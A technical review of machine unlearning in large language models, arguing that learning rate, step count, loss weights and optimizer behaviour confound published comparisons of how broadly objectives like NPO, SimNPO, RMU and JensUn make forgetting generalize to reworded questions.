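# Unlearning strength and hyperparameter tuning as confounds in comparing how well unlearning objectives generalize

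## Unlearning objectives and the problem of comparing them

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps everything else. The usual motives for applying it to large language models are privacy, copyright and safety, because a model may repeat a private person's details, reproduce pages of a novel, or help someone build a biological weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending documents would be the surest remedy, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request. Most unlearning methods instead fine-tune the existing model briefly.

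The fine-tuning uses two sets of examples. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a widely used test bed of this kind. They had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a model on all of them. An unlearning method must then remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these authors appear nowhere else in the training data, researchers can train a second model that never saw the removed authors and use it as the standard for comparison. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as making the unlearned model behave like one trained on the retain set alone.

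Nobody has such a second model for facts that a model learned in its original training, so the retain set has to represent everything else the model knows. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of retain examples in that setting determines where the forgetting should stop.

### Forgetting a text and forgetting a fact

A forget set consists of strings, with one wording of each question and one wording of its answer. Training can reduce the probability of that answer after that question almost to zero while barely changing the model's responses to other wordings. The fact that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff can be worded in hundreds of ways, and someone who wants it removed needs unlearning to work for all of them. Maini and colleagues worried that unlearning might change outputs only around a particular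 query, "creating a false promise of unlearning".

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that training a model to forget a fact in one form often leaves the same knowledge largely intact in other forms. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple rewording raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, using only direct questions. Unlearning with a method called RMU reduced the share of facts the model revealed when asked directly from 92% to 4%. When the questions instead supplied the fact and asked for the event, the model revealed all of them.

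Here, breadth of forgetting means how far forgetting extends to phrasings and formats outside the forget set. Papers that propose a new method often report that it achieves broader forgetting than rival methods, and they attribute the difference to its objective, the loss function that training minimizes.

### The objectives

Nearly every objective has two terms, one for each set:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_F(\theta)+\lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(\theta)$$

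Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}_F$ the forget term, and $\mathcal{L}_R$ the retain term. The loss weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ set how much each term counts. In the formulas that follow, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability under the original model, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget and retain sets.

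Gradient ascent is ordinary language-model training run backwards. It lowers the log-probability of the answers in the forget set, and has no retain term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This loss has no lower limit. Each halving of an answer's probability lowers the loss by another 0.69, however small the probability already is, and a long enough run makes the model output gibberish.

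Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set, so that the model goes on learning the answers it should keep:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}=\lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}+\lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

A common variant replaces the retain term with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It holds the model's outputs on retain questions close to the original model's outputs, whether or not those were correct:

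$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA+KL}}=\lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}+\lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, treats each forget answer as a response that a human rater has rejected. It lowers the answer's probability relative to the original model's:

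$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The NPO loss and its gradient approach zero once the answer has become much less likely than it was before unlearning, and the constant $\beta$ controls how soon this happens. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient of NPO becomes that of gradient ascent as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, so gradient ascent is a limiting case of NPO.

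*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) argues that the comparison with the original model biases NPO, and proposes SimNPO, which drops it. SimNPO lowers the answer's probability per token, with $|y|$ the answer's length in tokens, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\gamma$ a margin that users often set to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

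RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and works inside the network. Write $M_\theta(x)$ for the model's internal activations at a chosen layer when it reads $x$. RMU drives these activations toward a random vector $\mathbf{u}$, scaled by a constant $c$, on forget texts, and holds them in place on retain texts:

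$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\lambda_F\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\|M_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2\right]+\lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\|M_\theta(x)-M_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2\right]$$

The vector must stay fixed throughout a run. *Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that drawing a new one at every step pushes the activations in conflicting directions, so they end up roughly where they began.

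Refusal training replaces the unwanted answer with a refusal $\tilde{y}$, such as "I don't know", and teaches the model to give it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}=\mathbb{E}_F\left[-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x)\right]$$

JensUn, from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, also aims at a refusal (the string "No idea") but measures the distance to it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, this is $\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$. JensUn draws the model toward the refusal on forget questions and toward the original model's outputs on retain questions, token by token:

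$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JensUn}}=\lambda_F\,\mathbb{E}_F\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\tilde{y}_{<t})\,\|\,\delta_{\tilde{y}_t}\big)+\lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}_R\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\delta_{\tilde{y}_t}$ is the distribution that puts all its probability on the $t$-th token of the refusal. The divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$ (about 0.69) per token, whereas the refusal-training loss grows without limit as the refusal becomes less likely.

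Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort such methods by how they treat the forget set. Gradient ascent and its relatives, including NPO and SimNPO, drive the outputs away from the original, RMU scrambles the internal representation, and refusal methods replace the answer with a set response. Even so, results listed under the same method name can come from different objectives. "NPO" usually means NPO plus ordinary training on the retain set, with some pair of loss weights, and Dorna and colleagues found that the existing code for two popular benchmarks used two different formulations of it.

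### Held-out phrasings

A held-out phrasing is a question about a target fact in a form absent from the forget set. Researchers vary the form in several ways. The direct, reversed and indirect questions in the table come from SUITE, the data set of Peleg and colleagues, and the other two are illustrations.

| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Nothing: the usual training form | "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" |
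| Paraphrase | The wording | At what point after launch, in seconds, did Challenger come apart? |
| Reversed question | The fact is in the question, and the topic is the answer | "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" |
| Indirect question | The topic's name is missing, so the model must first work out what the question refers to | "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?" |
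| Changed format | A blank to fill or options to choose from | Challenger broke apart ___ seconds after liftoff. |

Two papers can both report robustness to paraphrase but have tested very different things, because "paraphrase" covers many kinds of rewording. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies 25 types, from changing punctuation to restructuring the sentence, to the 4,000 TOFU questions. This produces 52,916 rewordings, which it then translates into 40 languages.

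Whether a form counts as held out also depends on the training data. Peleg and colleagues ran the same methods twice, once training on direct questions alone and once on SUITE's own training set, which includes reversed questions and a more finely graded retain set. NPO left 92% of the Challenger facts recoverable by a reversed question when trained on direct questions alone, but none when trained on SUITE's data, and accuracy on retained questions fell only from 40.8% to 39.8%. The loss function was the same both times, so a comparison of objectives means little unless they all train on the same examples.

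Scoring matters as much. Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every wording tried. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 when the model correctly answers wording $j$ of question $i$, and 0 otherwise. The share of $n$ facts that survive $k$ wordings is then

$$S_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max(c_{i1},\dots,c_{ik})$$

This share can only rise as $k$ grows, so a paper that tries fifteen paraphrases will tend to find more surviving knowledge than one that tries three. For retained knowledge, the same authors average over wordings. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) defends this difference by arguing that a paraphrase can lead a healthy model to give an equally valid answer in different words, which a worst-case score would penalize.

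### Measuring what the model has lost

Utility loss is the drop in performance on retained knowledge or general tasks that unlearning causes. Maini and colleagues test for it on data increasingly distant from the forget set: the other fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. They combine the probability of the right answer, its word overlap with the model's output (ROUGE), and a "truth ratio" that compares wrong answers with a reworded right one. They call the combined score model utility, but *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses that name for the average ROUGE score alone.

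Work on real-world facts relies on other measures. Retained accuracy is the share of retain questions answered correctly, usually as judged by a second language model. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. A repetitiveness score uses the variety of two- and three-word sequences in the output to detect a model that keeps repeating itself. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the unlearned model's response to the original model's, with a tie counted as half a win, so 0.5 means no visible damage.

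These measures can give very different results. Singh and colleagues unlearned 100 lesser-known historical facts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SimNPO and JensUn both lowered the model's MMLU score from 59.6 to 57.7, but their win rates were 0.10 and 0.48 respectively. MMLU tests only which of a few options the model rates most probable, so a model that can no longer write a proper response may still rank the options correctly.

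Accuracy on retain questions can also mislead if those questions were used in training. In the Challenger experiments, the original model answered 27.7% of the retain questions used in training, and the model unlearned with NPO answered 76.5%. On new questions about the same topics, the original scored 36.0% and the NPO model 20.8%. The NPO model had learned those particular answers through the retain term while losing related knowledge, so utility comparisons should use retain questions that were not used in training. Peleg and colleagues call such damage over-forgetting. They test for it systematically using questions at 16 levels of distance from the topic, questions that copy the forget questions' sentence pattern, and questions that merely share a word with them, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

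### The confound

Published rankings of objectives are unstable. *Simplicity Prevails* reports that SimNPO beat NPO on three benchmarks, and Dorna and colleagues ranked SimNPO first of eight methods. But on the historical facts, Singh and colleagues found that SimNPO left 32% recoverable under some wording and NPO only 6%. On a set of questions about famous people, with a different model, the order reversed again, with 42.7% for SimNPO and 50.4% for NPO. These experiments used the same formulas but different models, forget sets and training settings. On the historical facts, where NPO forgot more, it also lost more retained accuracy, falling to 44.8% against SimNPO's 50.4%, though SimNPO was the more damaged model by win rate.

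Suppose a paper compares unlearning methods A and B on 100 facts and runs both at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

| Run (invented figures) | Learning rate | Facts recoverable by paraphrase | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 90 | 60% |
| A, as published | 0.00001 | 10 | 50% |
| B, as published | 0.00001 | 35 | 57% |
| B, pushed harder | 0.00002 | 10 | 50% |

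The published rows make A's objective appear to spread forgetting further because the paper applied stronger unlearning with A than with B. A lowered retained accuracy by ten points and B by only three. Raising B's learning rate until it also lowers retained accuracy by ten points eliminates the 25-fact gap. If B had instead reached only 20 facts at that learning rate, A would keep an advantage of 10, and the other 15 would have come from the settings.

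The runs differed in unlearning strength, which is how far a run pushes the model away from its original behavior on the forget set. Strength depends jointly on the objective, the learning rate, the number of steps and the loss weights, so runs with the same learning rate can differ in strength. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) notes that the best learning rate depends on the objective, the model size and the size of the forget set.

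*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) varied the learning rate of several methods on TOFU and compared each result with a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. At the default rate of 0.00001, the established methods fell short of that standard, and doubling the rate was enough to make most of them overshoot it. The paper's own method, SHIFT, stayed close to the standard as the rate changed. Tolerating a badly chosen setting is a real merit, but it is different from forgetting more broadly.

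### Two forms of the claim

Differences in unlearning strength may explain reported differences in breadth. The strong version of this hypothesis is that if two objectives train on the same data with equal strength, forgetting will generalize equally well to held-out phrasings, whatever the loss function. Researchers usually match strength by matching utility loss, which is an imperfect proxy. Even one pair of objectives that differed in breadth after being fairly matched for strength would refute the strong version, provided the result was well replicated.

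In the weak form of the claim, much of the reported difference between objectives comes from unlearning strength. Let $\Delta_{\text{pub}}$ be the gap in breadth at the published settings and $\Delta_{\text{match}}$ the gap that remains after matching strength. The strong form predicts that $\Delta_{\text{match}}=0$ for every pair of objectives. The weak form predicts only that $\Delta_{\text{match}}$ is usually much smaller than $\Delta_{\text{pub}}$, which no single pair can confirm or refute.

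The Challenger results of Peleg and colleagues partly support the suspicion but also provide some evidence against its strong form. After training on direct questions only, GradDiff left 8% of the facts recoverable by a reversed question, while NPO left 92%. GradDiff also cut retained accuracy from 51.1% to 23.8%, whereas the NPO model still scored 40.8%, so unlearning strength could account for much of the gap in recoverable facts.

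Unlearning strength less easily explains the difference between JensUn and RMU. Their retained accuracy was nearly the same, at 45.7% and 46.9%, but reversed questions recovered 12% of the facts after JensUn and all of them after RMU. These figures cover one topic of 25 facts, so each fact changes the recovery rate by four percentage points, and several of the researchers had helped create JensUn. The results also cover only one setting per method, so they don't show whether stronger unlearning would have lowered the recovery rate for RMU, or how much retained accuracy RMU would have lost.

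## How learning rate, steps and loss weights set unlearning strength

Each training step depends on the gradient of the loss as well as on the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, a step moves the parameters by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient on one batch of examples. As long as the gradient stays roughly constant, the total movement after $T$ steps is

$$\theta_T-\theta_0\approx-\eta\,T\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)$$

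Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, derive a version of this formula and use it to predict side effects. Let $R$ be the model's prediction loss on any set of texts. Unlearning changes it by about

$$R(\theta_T)-R(\theta_0)\approx-\eta\,T\,\nabla R\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

The G-effect is the dot product $\nabla R\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}$. A negative G-effect means that training raises the prediction loss on those texts. This is the goal for the forget set, but it is damage on any other text.

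In this approximation, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. The approximation soon fails because the gradient differs between objectives and changes during the run. Much of the difference in strength between objectives comes from how their gradients change as the model forgets.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

The gradient of gradient ascent is simply the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

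$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_F\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

For a token with probability $p$ and raw score $z$, the number that the model's last layer converts into that probability, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$. This derivative is only 0.01 for a well-memorized token with $p=0.99$, but 0.999 at $p=0.001$. Under gradient ascent, the gradient on $z$ therefore starts small, grows as the model forgets, and stays near its maximum even after the answer is gone.

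Wang and colleagues observed this when they used gradient ascent over about 60 steps to make Llama-2-7B forget 10 of the fictitious authors in TOFU. The G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, mostly between steps 20 and 40. For gradient ascent, this G-effect is minus the squared length of the gradient, so the gradient's length had grown to about 590. The G-effect on other data fell in much the same way. But before step 20, the forgetting could outweigh the damage to performance on other data.

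They blame a factor of $1/p$, which appears when $\nabla\log p$ is written as $\nabla p/p$ and which exceeded $10^{17}$ around step 30. The gradient grows less than this factor does, because $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$. Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), multiplies each token's term by $p^\alpha$, which reduces the gradient from tokens the model has already forgotten. They compare its effect to early stopping.

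NPO has a similar brake. Write $r=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one. The original model is fixed, so $\nabla\log r=\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)\right]=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log r=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

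This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight. At the start, $r=1$ and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same for both objectives. The table shows how the weight changes as the answer becomes less likely.

| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
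| 20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.00009 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.00000000003 |

For a fall of 20 at $\beta=0.1$, $r^\beta=e^{-2}\approx0.135$, and the weight is $0.27/1.135\approx0.24$. At $\beta=0.5$, $r^\beta=e^{-10}\approx0.000045$, and the weight is about 0.00009. The same learning rate therefore gives a push about 2,600 times weaker at $\beta=0.5$ than at $\beta=0.1$.

A fall of 20 is also less than it seems if the answer is long. Spread evenly over 40 tokens, it leaves each token with 61% of its original probability, so NPO with $\beta=0.5$ has practically stopped while the wording is still fairly likely. On a five-token answer, the same fall leaves each token with less than 2% of its original probability. SimNPO divides by the answer's length, which removes this dependence but also scales its gradient down. With the margin $\gamma$ at zero, its weight is

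$$\frac{2}{|y|}\cdot\frac{q^\beta}{1+q^\beta}$$

where $q$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Since $q$ is at most 1, the weight on a 40-token answer can never exceed 1/40.

The fading weight also changes the effect of extra steps. Suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-probability by a constant amount $a$. The total fall after $T$ steps is then $d=aT$. Under NPO each step lowers it by $a$ times the weight, which is close to $2ae^{-\beta d}$ once $d$ is large, and adding up the steps gives

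$$d\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+2a\beta T)$$

Late in a run, doubling the steps doubles the fall in log-probability under gradient ascent, but adds only about 7 to it under NPO with $\beta=0.1$ and 1.4 with $\beta=0.5$. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression in 2024, showing that the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, no retain term, and forget examples that barely overlap, so it explains why gradient ascent collapses but doesn't predict how quickly a language model will collapse.

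Wang and colleagues argue that NPO's weighting of forget examples does more than slow unlearning, which gradient ascent could also achieve with a well-chosen stopping point. They compared each example's weight with the damage its gradient would do elsewhere, and found that NPO tends to give larger weights to examples that do little damage. A change of learning rate can't reproduce this, because it scales all examples equally. But the examples NPO favors also contribute less to forgetting, and NPO wrongly gives middling weights to some of the most damaging ones. So NPO preserves utility better partly because of how it weights examples and partly because it unlearns less strongly.

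### Steps, batch size and early stopping

Papers usually report epochs, or passes through the forget set. With $n$ forget examples, batches of $B$ and $k$ epochs, the number of steps is $T=kn/B$. Wang and colleagues used 5 epochs with batches of 16, and Zhang and colleagues used 10 epochs with batches of 32, so both took about 60 steps to remove 10 TOFU authors. At a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. Larger batches partly make up for this because they average out noise, so successive steps point in more similar directions. Summed over all steps, a learning rate that rises linearly from zero to its peak and then falls linearly back to zero is half as large as a constant rate at that peak.

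When the number of passes is fixed, a larger forget set means more steps and stronger unlearning. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate and 5 passes to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors from Llama-2-7B, which took about 13, 60 and 125 steps. The table gives extraction strength, a memorization score based on the shortest prefix of an answer from which the model completes the rest exactly. Each cell lists the score for retained answers, then the score for answers in the forget set. All runs include a KL retain term.

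| Objective | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO, β = 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.14 |
| WGA | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.47 / 0.01 | 0.66 / 0.03 |

When the forget set has 2 authors, gradient ascent and NPO look similar, though gradient ascent has forgotten more, but with 20 authors gradient ascent has destroyed the model. A paper that tested only 2 authors would therefore reach a different conclusion about the two objectives than one that tested only 20. Larger forget sets also contain more to forget, so the difference in step count may not explain the whole change.

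In refusal training, extra steps may reverse the forgetting. Wang and colleagues found that one such method removed knowledge only early in the run and could later help the model relearn it. After 5 passes on 10 authors, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.84, higher than before unlearning. The model had learned a new answer, but the old one was no harder to complete from its opening words.

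Early stopping is the usual way to control gradient ascent. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 2 authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. Forget quality is a statistical measure of how closely the unlearned model's outputs match those of a model never trained on those authors, so it is low after either too little or too much unlearning. They found no pattern that predicted when to stop gradient ascent, whereas NPO's forget quality reached a plateau. NPO is therefore easier to use, but a late checkpoint of gradient ascent still understates the forget quality that objective can reach. For their main comparison on TOFU, they used each method's checkpoint with the highest forget quality.

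### RMU's coefficient and layer

RMU has no answer probability in its forget term, so its push follows a different course. The gradient of that term with respect to the activations is

$$\nabla_{M}\,\|M_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2=2\left(M_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right)$$

The gradient with respect to the activations has a size of twice the distance between the current activations and the target $c\,\mathbf{u}$, so it shrinks as the activations approach the target. A larger steering coefficient $c$ makes the initial gradient larger and also increases the distance the activations must move to reach the target. That distance remains larger even if the optimizer rescales the gradient.

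The target's distance from zero depends on the length of $\mathbf{u}$ as well as the coefficient $c$. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. If each entry of $\mathbf{u}$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the vector has a length of about 37, and $c=2$ puts the target about 74 units from zero. If the code first rescales $\mathbf{u}$ to length 1, the same $c$ puts the target 2 units away. Typical activations also differ in size between layers and models, so runs with $c=2$ in two papers may be very different.

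RMU's forget term can change only the parameters up to the layer it targets, because activations at that layer don't depend on parameters in later layers. Targeting a later layer lets the term change more of the network and leaves fewer unchanged layers to process the scrambled activations.

Wang and colleagues tested RMU with coefficients $c=0$, 1 and 5 at layers 11, 22 and 33 of Llama-2-7B, counting the output end as layer 33. The G-effect varied greatly with both coefficient and layer, and they warn that a bad choice can work against unlearning. The deepest layer was unstable, and they recommend the middle of the network. Even there, damage to other data closely tracked the forgetting, much as in gradient ascent. Their benchmark used layer 21 with $c=2$ for Llama-2-7B and layer 9 with $c=4$ for Phi-1.5, a smaller model. A single RMU result at one layer and one coefficient is therefore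 weak evidence about RMU as an objective.

### Why Adam cancels a constant

Most unlearning code uses Adam or its variant AdamW in place of plain gradient descent. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square, and moves the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiply the whole loss by a constant $k$. Then $\hat m$ becomes $k\hat m$, $\hat v$ becomes $k^2\hat v$ and its square root becomes $k\sqrt{\hat v}$. The factor $k$ cancels, except for the effect of $\epsilon$, which matters only when gradients are extremely small. On the first step $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so practically every parameter moves by exactly $\eta$, up or down, whatever the objective.

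Suppose a method has only a forget term, as gradient ascent does. Raising its weight $\lambda_F$ from 1 to 10 would make plain gradient descent ten times stronger, but it hardly changes a run with Adam. Once there is a retain term, the combined gradient is

$$\lambda_F\,g_F+\lambda_R\,g_R=\lambda_F\left(g_F+\frac{\lambda_R}{\lambda_F}\,g_R\right)$$

with $g_F$ and $g_R$ the gradients of the two terms. Adam cancels the $\lambda_F$ in front and leaves the ratio $\lambda_R/\lambda_F$. Weights of 1 and 2 give almost the same run as weights of 10 and 20. A paper that tries several forget weights for a method with no retain term has hardly tuned it at all, however long the list. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a maximum length, removes constants in a similar way. Wang and colleagues clipped at a length of 1, far below the 590 that gradient ascent reached.

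Adam does not cancel NPO's fading weight, because that weight changes during the run. With the usual settings, $\hat v$ averages over roughly the last thousand steps, and many unlearning runs are much shorter. The large early gradients stay in the denominator, so the later, smaller ones produce smaller steps. In a run with a retain term, the retain gradient also makes up a growing share of each step as the NPO gradient shrinks, even though the loss weights stay fixed.

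### The same learning rate for different objectives

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, published learning-rate sweeps that show how far apart objectives can be at identical settings. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and then tried to remove the Korean. They compared GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, an objective that pulls the model's predictions on forget texts toward a uniform distribution over all tokens. These are the results at a learning rate of 0.00001:

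| Objective | Steps | Prediction loss on Korean | Prediction loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 3.47 | 4.94 |
| GradDiff | 100 | 30.6 | 5.03 |
| MaxEnt | 100 | 11.3 | 4.94 |
| RMU | 500 | 7.3 | 5.46 |

Raising the learning rate eightfold changed the losses very little. GradDiff's loss on Korean stayed between 30.6 and 35.1 at all eight rates, and its loss on English between 4.99 and 5.08. MaxEnt's loss on Korean stayed between 11.3 and 12.4. Switching the objective changed the forget loss by about 20, while varying the learning rate changed it by less than 5.

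The gap follows from the formulas. The model chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of $\log 256{,}000\approx12.5$. MaxEnt trains the model toward a uniform guess, so its loss approaches that value and training doesn't push it further. GradDiff has no such limit. At a loss of 30.6, the model gives the correct Korean token a typical probability of about 1 in 19 trillion, far below random guessing. The small damage to English is probably due largely to the task, since two languages are easier to separate than two facts about the same space shuttle.

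A second experiment was far more sensitive to the learning rate. Lee and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on arithmetic, then used 10 steps of GradDiff to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

| Learning rate | Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| 0.000007 | 83.3% | 90.8% |
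| 0.000008 | 1.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 74.8% |
| 0.00002 | 0% | 18.3% |
| 0.00003 | 28.0% | 80.3% |
| 0.00004 | 17.8% | 79.0% |

Raising the learning rate by one seventh took GradDiff from almost no forgetting to almost complete forgetting. Beyond that point, raising the rate further did not reliably strengthen unlearning, and the results were erratic. MaxEnt, also run for 10 steps, reached its best compromise (1.3% and 79.5%) at 0.00009, about eleven times the rate that suited GradDiff. Using the same rate for both methods would probably have made one of them look bad. Similarly, doubling the default rate on TOFU took most methods from too little forgetting to too much.

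### The balance between forgetting and retaining

Under Adam, the ratio of the loss weights determines how much the forget and retain terms each contribute to a step. Zhang and colleagues varied this ratio when using NPO to remove 20 TOFU authors, raising the retain weight from 0 to 5. Model utility rose throughout, but forget quality rose only until the weight reached about 2 and then fell. They suggest that the retain term at first preserves the normal form of an answer while NPO removes its content, but that beyond 2 it outweighs the NPO term. They needed a retain weight of 5 to remove half of the authors and 12 to remove nine tenths.

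The same ratio of loss weights can produce very different runs, because the weights multiply gradients that already differ in length. Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, ran GradDiff with a retain weight of $c$ and a forget weight of $1-c$ on the same task. Each cell gives memorization of the forget set, then performance on retained questions, both measured by word overlap. Nearly all the models scored 1.00 on both before unlearning.

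| Model | c = 0.9 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

GradDiff with equal weights removed nearly all memorization in Phi-1.5 but almost none in Mistral-7B. Part of this difference may arise because Jin and colleagues trained the two largest models by updating only a small set of added parameters. Even so, the same weights clearly do not produce the same unlearning strength in every model.

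The kind of retain term also matters. When Wang and colleagues added different retain terms to NPO without any extra weighting, the KL term protected other data more strongly than ordinary training on the retain answers did. Unlike the ordinary training loss, the KL term has a gradient of exactly zero at the first step, when the model still matches the original, so it begins to counteract damage only after some has occurred.

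NGDiff, the last column of the table, is Jin and colleagues' own method and deals with the unequal lengths directly. It scales both gradients to length 1 at every step before combining them:

$$g_{\text{NGDiff}}=\frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|}-\frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|}$$

Here $g_F$ is the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, so the minus sign makes that loss rise. This amounts to choosing a new $c$ at each step. If the forget gradient is nine times as long as the retain gradient, $c$ becomes 0.9. With $\phi$ the angle between the two gradients, the combined direction satisfies

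$$g_R\cdot g_{\text{NGDiff}}=\|g_R\|(1-\cos\phi)\ge0,\qquad g_F\cdot g_{\text{NGDiff}}=-\|g_F\|(1-\cos\phi)\le0$$

A small enough step along it therefore both lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. This isn't guaranteed with a fixed $c$.

The guarantee fails if the step is too large, so NGDiff also sets its own learning rate. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss slightly ahead of and behind the current parameters, fits a parabola, and picks the rate at the parabola's minimum. It doesn't use the forget loss to choose the rate because that loss has no maximum. With a fixed rate on Phi-1.5, NGDiff failed to unlearn at 0.00001 and halved the model's retained score at 0.0001.

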